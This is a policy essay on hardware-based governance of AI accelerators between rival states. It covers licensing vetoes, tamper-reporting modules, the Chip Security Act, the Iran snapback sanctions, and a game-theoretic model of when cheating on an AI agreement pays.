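### A mutual veto as a form of deterrence

Some strategists would welcome rivals being able to stop each other's accelerators. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage can range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training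 run to physical strikes on data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy and conclude that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. If they are right, rivals can already stop a state's AI projects, and a governance module only gives them another way to do it.

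Their claim that sabotage is easy is open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how vulnerable a large, well-funded project with state backing would be to a cyberattack, given that its security would probably be much better than today's. If such projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites other sceptics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose reply is titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

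That criticism is also the best argument for a built-in veto, which would give states an option short of missiles. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI hardware through operating licences, and call it a less explosive variant of MAIM. The veto would give a state that is falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, though they would not expect anyone to use it regularly. They also consider the view that such a veto is justified in principle because AI development could affect humanity's survival, so all the major stakeholders should have to consent to it.

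A veto through licences would affect every accelerator that needs the withheld signature, whereas a strike hits one site and a cyberattack usually hits one project. This makes the veto a stronger threat but a poorly targeted one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing AI infrastructure far from population centres, presumably to limit civilian harm in an attack, but distance would not protect civilian work from a fleet-wide veto. Aarne and Petrie suggest a narrower veto that covers only new kinds of frontier training run or large new deployments, though they expect it to be difficult to implement.

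The veto could also stop all the accelerators at once, which would be very difficult with strikes or cyberattacks. If they all ran a ruleset with the same expiry date, they would lock on the same day. Staggered licences would give diplomats more time. If 100,000 accelerators had 90-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, about 1,100 would stop each day after a refusal, and half would still be running after 45 days. Davidad, however, wants rules that governments can update about every ten minutes in an AI emergency. If accelerators halted whenever an update failed to arrive, anyone who could block the updates could stop them within minutes.

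Whether a rival could deny triggering a shutdown depends on how it did so. An open refusal to sign leaves little doubt about who is responsible, which suits deterrence because the target knows whose demands it has to meet. Unlike a missile strike, the refusal can also be reversed, by signing again. Hendrycks and colleagues call for clearly communicated escalation ladders, so that each side knows which steps would follow which provocation. A forged alarm or a planted flaw is hard to trace and hard to reverse. The target may not know whom to negotiate with and could retaliate against the wrong country. A module that destroys accelerators automatically therefore gives rivals another covert weapon, whereas a licensing veto gives them an open and reversible one.

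But the veto restrains both sides only while both remain vulnerable to it. Aarne and Petrie's most worrying case is an approver that has secretly found a way around the modules on its own accelerators. It could then refuse to sign updates for everyone else and become the only state still able to do frontier work. A rival that discovered this might turn to the strikes the veto was supposed to replace. Neither side could easily confirm that the other was still vulnerable, and both would have good reason to keep a hidden stock of accelerators without modules. I prefer the veto to relying on missiles, but only if enclosures and inspections are good enough to make a secret workaround unlikely. Today's enclosures probably can't keep out a determined state.

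### Forged alarms without a shutdown

A rival has less to gain from a forged alarm if the module only reports tampering, because the accelerators keep running. But a forged alarm could still get the owner accused of cheating. A third country might forge one to turn two blocs against each other, or a party to the agreement might do so to create an excuse to leave. Someone who had stolen a module's signing key could sign a false report of tampering as easily as a false report that all is well.

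Cankaya proposes investigations that end in a verdict of error or malice. These would have to allow for malice by someone other than the owner, which could be difficult to establish because a broken seal looks the same whoever broke it, and the owner is the obvious suspect. The owner would also have reason to claim that a rival had framed it, even if this was false.

A saboteur may be able to cause a shutdown even if the module only reports tampering. The module still loses its signing key in a break-in, and without the key the hardware can't be verified. If the agreement requires unverifiable hardware to be switched off, the shutdown still happens, but more slowly. The delay gives people a chance to notice, for example, that 50 seals broke just after the same contractor visited.

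Forged alarms can also overwhelm inspectors. Suppose two inspectors need a day to investigate each broken seal. The 2.7 innocent alarms a day in a fleet of 100,000 would occupy five or six inspectors. Another 135 forged alarms a day would raise the total to about 275, as many as the IAEA regularly has in the field. If the inspectors could visit only 20 of the affected enclosures each day, a real break-in would have about a one-in-seven chance of a prompt visit.

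If a rival cut a data centre's network link, all the modules there would stop reporting at once. But this would waste less of inspectors' time, because once the link returned they could use the modules' logs to clear the owner without a visit.

An outsider would find it hard to disturb 135 enclosures a day, but the owner could do it easily. An owner planning to cheat might set off alarms in its own data centre for months, blame the sensors, and open the enclosures it wanted once inspectors had stopped responding quickly. If the modules shut down automatically, the owner would lose the use of an accelerator with each alarm, perhaps permanently, but it would lose almost nothing if they only reported. The agreement could charge owners for inspections above a certain number, but a rival could then forge alarms to increase an owner's charges.

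## Why do states object to a shutdown they do not control?

A government may distrust an automatic shutdown even if nobody ever forges an alarm, because a device it cannot overrule would stop accelerators on its territory under rules that foreigners helped to write. The word "sovereignty" covers at least three complaints about this, which need different remedies.

One reason is that whoever controls the shutdown could use it to coerce other states. Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, a March 2024 commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, responds to two other think tanks that wanted American chips to need regular licences. In his example, an Indian company buys 10,000 GPUs from Nvidia and resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could disable the GPUs by refusing further licences. But they could also disable the GPUs of an Indian company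 that had resold nothing, perhaps to win a trade dispute. A report-only module gives nobody that option. Its records might support a demand for sanctions, but whoever made the demand would still have to persuade other governments.

A state would also lose its say in what happens after an accusation. In January 2003 North Korea could dispute the IAEA's demands in public and choose its own response, leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under an automatic shutdown, a state's accelerators would be off before it could contest the accusation or offer a milder remedy, such as an inspection or the suspension of one project. A report would let the state do both before any penalty, though the agreement might still oblige it to accept a tribunal's finding.

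The remaining complaint is that essential services could stop even if everyone acted in good faith. If one tenant of a data centre committed a genuine violation, the shutdown might also halt a hospital's image-reading software running in the same building, or an army's logistics software during a war. Report-only modules avoid this unless the agreement requires owners to switch off hardware whose activity can no longer be verified.

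Reporting may also make the host state fear spying. An enclosure can halt an accelerator without sending a message, but a reporting module has to send information abroad and could send more than the agreement allows. In China's dispute with Nvidia, the fear of spying mattered as much as the fear of a shutdown.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The H20 is an accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to reach or control the chip) in the H20. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

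Nvidia published a longer answer on 5 August. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia also distinguished hardware backdoors from software features that the user controls. An owner who can turn a feature off has little to fear from its supplier. Nvidia wanted to sell chips in both countries, so its statement is better evidence of what buyers feared than of what engineers could safely build.

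Nvidia's 2025 distinction has since become harder to maintain. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in early December 2026 that Nvidia would require some "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a program that can show where Nvidia's processors are during US government audits. Eastland describes a tracking tool, not an off-switch, but a customer that has to install it doesn't control it in the sense Nvidia meant in 2025.

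Suspicions of this kind are hard to dispel, because a seller can demonstrate what a chip does but can hardly prove that no hidden function exists among its tens of billions of transistors. Castro pointed out that Americans had similar fears about foreign technology. When he wrote, the Biden administration was worried that China might remotely disable connected vehicles on American roads or cranes in American ports. He thought even close US allies might find it hard to accept an American off-switch in their computers. His argument is strong against a switch that one country holds over another, but weaker against a module that both countries build and apply to themselves, which he doesn't consider.

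### How the Chip Security Act dropped the off-switch

American lawmakers pursued chip tracking mainly through the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored it in May 2025 with seven original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. One of them, the former physicist Bill Foster, initially led the push for the bill. According to Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act*, Foster claimed that Nvidia would add a "kill switch" to make its chips useless if they ended up in China.

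The original bill did not order one, but it told the Department of Commerce to study further measures. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, objected that these included modifying how a chip works, either by slowing it down or with a kill switch. Later versions moved away from that idea, and also weakened the duty to report tampering:

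| Date | Version | Disabling chips | Reports of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Bill as introduced | Commerce would study ways to modify a chip's functions | Exporters must report credible information |
| July 2025 | Redraft | A clause disclaims any requirement for a kill switch | Exporters must report credible information |
| March 2026 | Text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42–0 | Disclaimer very probably kept | Commerce must write a rule that includes a reporting duty |
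| June 2026 | Amendment offered to the annual defence bill | Disclaimer kept, study of modifying functions gone | Commerce's rule may include a reporting duty |

The disclaimer is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) and, with small changes, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The committee voted between those dates, so its text very probably had the clause too. Under the clause, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places.)

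This clause prevents the Act from being read as an order to require a kill switch, but leaves open whether the Secretary could choose to require one. It is therefore weaker than the ban on kill switches described by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act. The June 2026 text also directs the Secretary to study any appropriate method of preventing unauthorised use, and allows "enhanced" mechanisms to become compulsory later. A court might read the clause as a limit on that power, but foreign governments cannot be certain from the clause alone that a kill switch will not be required.

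*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which required Commerce to demand reports when a check failed to confirm that a chip was still in permitted hands, including when there was evidence of tampering. A late change in June replaced "includes a reporting requirement" with "may include", so Commerce would no longer have to demand reports. Both texts allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due. An owner could therefore fix a faulty sensor or a broken network link before facing an accusation, which an automatic shutdown would not allow.

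Huizenga had already tried to add the Act to the previous year's defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). On the second attempt, Eastland reported, House and Senate leaders agreed to include it in the final defence package, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed. People familiar with the talks told her that the Act and two related chip bills had undergone "minimal changes". Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law. The disclaimer had probably survived, but this was unconfirmed because congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

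### Why location checks suit an anti-smuggling law

The Chip Security Act has a narrower purpose than a governance module. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast wanted to be confident that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. That is more than eight times as many chips as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

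Smugglers depend on officials not knowing where the chips have gone. Once officials know, they can already prosecute the people involved and refuse the buyer any more exports. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Chip Security Act would give officials more information. It does not need a new penalty, because breaking its rules would count as breaking existing export control law.

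A location check is also a poor trigger for a shutdown. In the ping-based version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip 80 kilometres (50 miles) away could reply in as little as 0.8 milliseconds. If the chip's key is safe, a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since ten milliseconds of network congestion is long enough for a signal to reach a chip 1,000 kilometres further away and return. Officials can repeat the test or visit the site, whereas an automatic shutdown might halt a lawful accelerator because the network was busy.

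Another objection is that an off-switch could drive away customers. The July 2025 draft opens with the statement that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide, and its sponsors hoped that better tracking would let the government approve larger shipments to more countries. An off-switch would work against that aim. Castro expected any such mechanism to raise costs and push buyers towards foreign competitors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar commercial argument for tracking: if officials cannot tell where chips go, they have to block exports to whole regions where smuggling is a risk, and buyers there look for other suppliers.

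Location checks are also easier to introduce. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund mentions working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 that need only a software update, and data centres without an internet connection could use inspections instead. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He conceded that they never put this in writing.

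A location check does not stop a smuggled chip from working, so officials might learn that a shipment had reached a Chinese data centre and be unable to do anything about the chips. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would restore the foreign off-switch that the Chip Security Act disclaims. Governments that buy American chips therefore have reason to treat the disclaimer as something a later Congress could reverse.

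Even location checks treat countries unequally. The June 2026 text exempts chips inside the United States and lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. A data centre in Germany might have to verify the location of its accelerators while an identical one in Texas would not. The drafters evidently expected friction, because they told Commerce to work out how the rules would apply in countries whose laws require data to stay in the country.

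### Would building the module together help?

If rival states built the module jointly, much of this inequality would disappear, because each side would have the same devices on its own accelerators. Castro asks whether Americans would tolerate a foreign off-switch, and they would have to answer that before anyone asked the Chinese to accept one.

The states could also inspect the design before relying on it. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from open-source security projects such as OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra, which have few resources now but could have more if governments funded them. China's regulator could then read the design and assign its own engineers to the project, instead of summoning a foreign company for an explanation. Reading the design would not show whether a particular chip matched it, so the states would still need to supervise factories and test samples.

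The third advantage is consent. If every major state has to approve new rules, a state that later reaches a cap on computation has agreed to that cap, as a government agrees to a treaty it signs. This answers the complaint about coercion well, except that a rival could withhold a signature needed to keep the accelerators running.

However, a government may accept a cap and still deny that its training run exceeded it. Joint construction helps if the dispute is about counting, because both sides worked on the counter. It helps much less with a ban on a type of training, since the parties could agree on every operation the accelerators performed and still disagree about whether those operations amounted to the banned type. States that want to keep a say over alleged breaches would do best to allow automatic halts only for simple numerical limits and have people judge everything else.

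A joint design does almost nothing to protect essential services, because a shutdown stops a hospital's software just as abruptly even if the hospital's own government helped build the enclosure.

Duplicated processors would protect countries outside the two main blocs from a restriction hidden by one bloc, but not from one that both blocs agreed on openly, such as a cap on every other country's training runs. To block an open restriction, these countries would need votes of their own, and each additional vote would slow agreement.

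The early years would probably be the hardest. Aarne and Petrie expect the first modules to be improvised for specific chips, possibly without aiming for full international trust, and they think states would worry more about attacks on such devices over time. They propose that an international body adopt an interim standard based on existing technology while it develops a better one. A cautious government might accept an interim module that reports but refuse one that can halt its accelerators, because a flaw in the reporting module would do it less harm.

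### Equal rules and unequal dependence

Identical modules give more leverage to states that depend less on accelerators. Suppose one bloc relies on accelerators for 10% of its economic output and another for 1%, and that each can trigger a halt for both. A week-long halt would cost the first bloc 10% of that week's output and the second 1%. The second bloc's threat to trigger a halt would therefore be more credible, even though both had signed the same rules.

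The bloc with the most advanced AI industry therefore has grounds to refuse such a module. A bloc that is behind might welcome it, but would have worries too. A small country with a single data centre could not move urgent work to another site during a shutdown, as a large country could. A country that rents its computing from abroad may own no accelerators and have no vote, yet lose its services when the host's accelerators stop.

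Older accelerators also complicate the bargain, because a state with many that lack modules could keep working through a halt. Aarne and Petrie want a registry of AI chips without modules, partly to prevent states from stockpiling them in undeclared data centres. The registry would let the parties estimate how much computing power each would have left in a halt. Without it, each side might suspect the other of agreeing to share the risk of a halt while secretly keeping chips that would be unaffected.

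Negotiators could make the dependence less lopsided by limiting what a halt affects. If a halt stops only new frontier training runs, the bloc in the example loses research time but not 10% of its output. Its government might accept that, but would then need assurance that nobody could widen the halt later.

### No quick exit in a crisis

Arms control treaties usually let states leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put a country's supreme interests at risk. When a state leaves a reporting agreement, the other parties stop receiving its reports, but its accelerators keep working. Leaving a shutdown agreement may also mean losing the accelerators, just when the state believes itself in danger.

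Military planners would find this especially hard to accept. Their country might need to retrain a model to recognise a new enemy drone, exceed a limit in doing so, and have no time to request a rule change. If the response permanently disables accelerators, a mistake in the first week of a war could not be corrected before the war ended, because replacements might have to come from the enemy or its allies.

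The opposing argument is that a guarantee with an easy exit is worth little, because a government planning to break the agreement openly would use the exit. Three months of unrestricted work on 100,000 accelerators comes to 216 million accelerator-hours, about ten times the amount Meta recorded for Llama 3. A notice period that left the departing state free to compute would therefore give it enough accelerator time for a very large forbidden training run before it had formally left.

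No wording of the agreement can remove this conflict, because the other parties want the module specifically to stop a state from changing its mind. One compromise would let a departing state keep running existing services on its accelerators during the notice period, while frontier training stayed blocked. Its military could keep using its current models but could not train a much larger one. To make the promise of continued service believable, the module would need a minimum level of service that no party could switch off.

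### A guaranteed minimum of computation

Aarne and Petrie's baseline ruleset could supply that minimum. It is the limited set of permissions a device keeps when its rules expire, and they present it as a "bill of rights" as well as a fallback. To serve as a bill of rights, it would have to be permanent, so that no vote or missing signature could take it away.

The baseline has to be large enough to keep services running but too small for the training the agreement forbids. Restricting communication between accelerators could achieve both, since frontier training needs thousands of them working together and many services need only a few. RAND proposed a related mechanism for export controls, called a "fixed set", which lets a chip communicate only with preauthorised partners or below a certain speed. Castro, who rejects off-switches, considers the fixed set much narrower and significantly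 less controversial than licensing.

If the baseline lets accelerators work in groups of eight, one group running all year would perform about 70,000 accelerator-hours. It would need some 300 years to match the accelerator-hours in the Llama 3 records, and a rack of 72 would need about 34 years. But a country with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 groups of eight could try to split a forbidden training run among the groups. To prevent this, the baseline would have to limit the data that each group sends out, which might also slow down lawful services that handle images or video.

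A list of approved models would be stricter, but it would bring back some of the dependence that the minimum is supposed to remove, because somebody has to approve the models. If foreign governments had a say, they could refuse every update and leave the hospital with increasingly outdated software. Armed forces would be unwilling to submit their models for approval. The state could instead ask for a quota of exempt military accelerators, but the other parties would then have to decide how many unmonitored accelerators they could tolerate.

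The guarantee is also limited to accelerators whose rules have expired. It does not help when an accelerator has burned out its own circuits because a sensor detected a break-in. A country could protect its services from that loss only by keeping spare accelerators or insisting that its modules never destroy hardware. Since Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline very hard to build into early versions, the first states to accept an enforcing module would probably have to accept it without one.

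States could instead accept modules that only verify. Petrie and colleagues point out that verification gives states no new coercive power, which answers the complaint about coercion more directly than any quota or voting rule. But a software update could give the module other functions, so the host would want a device that physically cannot stop the accelerators, such as a passive tap on a cable. The host could confirm this by unplugging the tap's electronics and checking that the accelerators keep running. The other parties would get evidence of a violation but could not use the hardware to stop it, so they would have to rely on sanctions or other threats.

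## Does automatic shutdown deter cheating better than the threat of a response?

If a module cannot stop an accelerator, its reports discourage cheating only as far as governments fear how the other parties would respond. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, in which a state holds back because it expects the response to a violation to hurt it more than the violation would help. An alarm wired to a police station deters burglars in this way. Under deterrence by denial, a state holds back because it expects the violation to fail, as a burglar might when faced with a strong lock.

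Automatic shutdown deters mainly by denial, meaning that it keeps the cheat from finishing, although destroying the accelerators would also punish the cheat. Reporting relies mainly on the threat of punishment, but a quick enough response can also stop the cheat in time.

A state can secretly practise getting around an enclosure on accelerators it has reported as broken, accept the loss of those it ruins, and start cheating only when its method works. It has no similar way to test how its rivals would react. That uncertainty may make a cautious government hold back, though a reckless one may bet that nobody will act.

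### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought arms controllers paid too much attention to catching cheats and too little to what came next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND study, he argued that the risk of detection would probably not deter a violator unless the violator feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", while negotiators were debating how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban.

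Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes the main claim of Iklé’s article, that even a government that expects inspectors to catch it may cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

Iklé considered the possible reactions to a violation and found most of them weak. People around the world soon forget it. Economic and political sanctions work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the injured state may drop the sanctions if other business with the violator seems more important. He doubted that sanctions would achieve much without military measures.

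He divided those into restorative measures, which recreate the military situation that existed before the agreement, and punitive measures, which go further. Restoration is a poor deterrent because the cheat gains if it isn't caught and ends up no worse off if it is. Punitive measures, such as a lasting military build-up against the violator, can make cheating not worth the risk. But they also require the injured state to spend more on defence and accept the risks of a renewed arms race.

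The argument is easy to put into symbols. Let *p* be the chance that others detect a violation, *r* the chance that they respond effectively once they have detected it, *G* the gain from cheating without a response, and *L* the loss that a response inflicts. Suppose an effective response also removes the gain. Cheating is then worth

(1 − *pr*)*G* − *prL*

A purely restorative response imposes no loss (*L* = 0), so cheating benefits the cheater on average whenever *pr* is below 1. To deter cheating, the loss must exceed (1 − *pr*)/*pr* times the gain. If modules detect 95% of violations but governments respond to only 30% of those, the loss must be at least 2.5 times the gain. Perfect sensors would reduce that only to 2.3 times. With the original sensors, if governments responded to 90% of detected violations, a loss of 0.17 times the gain would be enough. A designer who wants a report-only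 module to deter cheating should therefore worry more about whether governments will respond than about the last few per cent of sensor performance.

Roberts, writing forty years after Iklé, found that arms control had gained many more institutions for handling violations, but that broad membership had created a new difficulty, because a violation that threatens some parties may not concern the others. For example, Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed limited interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

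Disputes over evidence also caused more trouble than Iklé had expected. In the 1980s, many US allies did not believe American allegations that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons. Roberts adds that some governments probably found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. A jointly built module with signed records would make that excuse harder to use, but a reluctant government could find another, as Iran's case shows.

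### What was automatic about the Iran sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators knew that a permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto any later attempt to restore the sanctions, so they wrote a procedure, known as snapback, in which a veto would restore them.

Under the resolution, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions relief in place. If it did not, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. No state could therefore veto their return, and a complaining state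 that was a permanent member could force it by vetoing the resolution to continue relief.

This resembles an operating licence more than a tamper sensor. Sanctions relief, like a licensed accelerator's permission to run, lapses unless somebody renews it.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions relief. A week later the Council rejected an extension of the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on schedule on 27 September, and AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025) quotes the UN's notice that all provisions of six earlier resolutions applied again. As the procedure's drafters intended, this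 happened even though Russia and China had opposed it throughout.

But people still had to decide to start the 30-day procedure. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, France's representative says that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019. So the three countries waited about six years before starting the procedure, and acted less than two months before the option expired. The British representative pointed out that it was enough for one participant to give notice of what it believed, so they did not have to prove anything to a tribunal.

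The three countries also kept some discretion after the notification. The resolution let the complaining state stop the 30-day countdown by reporting that the problem was resolved. The three countries said they would use the 30 days for talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its IAEA obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. They complained that Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

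The largest remaining discretion was in enforcement, because sanctions have an effect only if banks freeze accounts and customs officers stop shipments. Before the sanctions returned, Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts that monitors violations.

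It has failed that test so far. China and Russia maintain that the sanctions expired for good in October 2025. They rejected candidates for the panel and apparently opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The sanctions committee still had no chair in September 2026, when The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) described it as largely paralysed. A week later, both countries vetoed renewing the panel's mandate for another year. The Council had never approved the panel's members. Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) notes that the sanctions remained in force and that France was looking for other ways to enforce them.

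Snapback did not restore anyone's knowledge of the nuclear programme either. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after military attacks on Iran began. In late October 2026 the agency's director general was still asking for access to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

Two wars make it hard to judge what the sanctions would have achieved alone. Iran also had less to gain from complying by the time it broke the deal's limits, because the United States had left the deal and reimposed its own sanctions. China's representative blamed the crisis on these US actions. With the largest economy's share of the relief already gone, the threat to withdraw the remaining relief was much weaker.

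An automatic halt would avoid the enforcement problem, because an accelerator with an expired licence stops whether or not China and Russia approve. But if people had to declare a violation before the halt could start, that decision would remain as political as it was for Iran. Only a trigger that the module itself can evaluate, such as a broken seal or an exceeded limit, removes the need for a declaration.

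### When does cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a small game-theoretic model to ask whether two rival blocs would keep an AI agreement. Each can cooperate, by following the rules, or defect, by secretly breaking them to get ahead. Once the other side detects a defection, it abandons the rules too, and an unrestricted race begins. The model has four quantities:

- *U(C)* is the value to each bloc of continued cooperation, set to 1.
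- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A value of 1.5 means that a bloc prizes victory one and a half times as much as the agreement.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems.
- *P(W|D)* is the probability that the first bloc to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe. It is about 0.5 if the other side reacts at once, and higher if the defector can build a lead.

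Both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. A defector therefore gets something only if the race avoids catastrophe, which has probability 1 − *P(doom)*, and if it then wins, which has probability *P(W|D)*. Its expected payoff is the product of these probabilities and the value of victory. Cooperation is stable if that is less than the 1 it already has:

*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1

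For their main example, Aarne and Petrie take *U(W)* = 1.5 and *P(doom)* = 0.1. The first two factors multiply to 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9), so *P(W|D)* has to stay below 1/1.35, or 0.74. If quick detection holds it to 0.55, defecting is worth 0.74 and the agreement is stable. (The two 0.74s match by coincidence.) If a defector has a 0.80 probability of winning, defecting is worth 1.08, and each bloc has a reason to cheat.

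The 10% chance of catastrophe rests partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and Aarne and Petrie assume that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous. They have less to go on for the value of victory. A state that is nearly indifferent to further gains would have a *U(W)* near 1, but one that values territory and resources in proportion to their size might have a *U(W)* anywhere between 2 and 10. The limit on *P(W|D)* depends heavily on this choice:

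| Value of winning, *U(W)* | Limit if *P(doom)* = 0.05 | Limit if *P(doom)* = 0.1 | Limit if *P(doom)* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

No reporting system can help much in the bottom row, because even if the other side reacted instantly, the defector would still have about an even chance of winning, which is too tempting for a government that ambitious. Such a government would be deterred only if it expected cheating to fail or the punishment to be much worse than a race.

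In the model, defeat by a rival is also no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.3, the limit in the main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68, because losing the gamble would be less bad.

A bloc that is ahead before the agreement starts may not want to join. With an 80% chance of winning and the same value of victory, it would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above one in six. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing bloc could offer concessions. In the unstable example above, raising the value of cooperation to the leader from 1 to 1.1 would be enough.

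### A mistake in the printed threshold

Aarne and Petrie also state when racing would never pay, however good the defector's chances. They print the condition as *P(doom)* > 1/*U(W)*, which does not follow from their own inequality. The hardest case for stability is a defector certain to win, with *P(W|D)* = 1. The inequality then becomes *U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) < 1, which rearranges to

*P(doom)* > 1 − 1/*U(W)*

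The two versions agree only when *U(W)* is 2. At 1.5, the printed threshold is 67% and the correct one is 33%, so the mistake makes agreements look more fragile than the model implies. At 4, the printed threshold is 25% and the correct one is 75%. A reader relying on the printed version would think an agreement safe at a 30% chance of catastrophe, although a defector with a 90% chance of winning would expect a payoff of 2.52. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 limit, which comes directly from the inequality.

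Even the corrected threshold needs some caution because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, a defector with an overwhelming lead could slow down and use part of that lead to work on safety. That would lower the chance of catastrophe and make defecting attractive again.

### Fear of the other side going first

An agreement that satisfies the inequality can still collapse if the blocs distrust each other. Aarne and Petrie call the stable version of their game a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each bloc prefers to cooperate if the other does, but doesn't want to be the only one cooperating.

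A small extension of their example shows how much this matters. If both blocs defect at once, each has an even chance of winning the race and a payoff of 0.675. If one defects first and has a 70% chance of winning, its payoff is 0.945 and the other's is 0.405. Defecting against a faithful partner is still a mistake, since both blocs get 1 if neither defects. But a bloc does better to defect if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to defect is above 17%. If the first defector's chance of winning is only 55%, that threshold rises to 79%.

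Reliable reports therefore both expose cheating and let an honest government show that it is not preparing to defect, which matters most when a head start is valuable. A module that halts accelerators but reveals little would leave each side guessing whether the other's enclosures still work.

### Why a report may deter better than a shutdown

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification is likely to be more stable than one that enforces its own rules. Their conclusion assumes that the rules of the verification-based agreement deal with the dangers as long as verification works.

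Their reason is that, under a verification agreement, the hardware doesn't restrain either side. A state can break the rules suddenly, but its rival can stop complying as soon as it finds out, so the head start is short and *P(W|D)* stays near 0.5.

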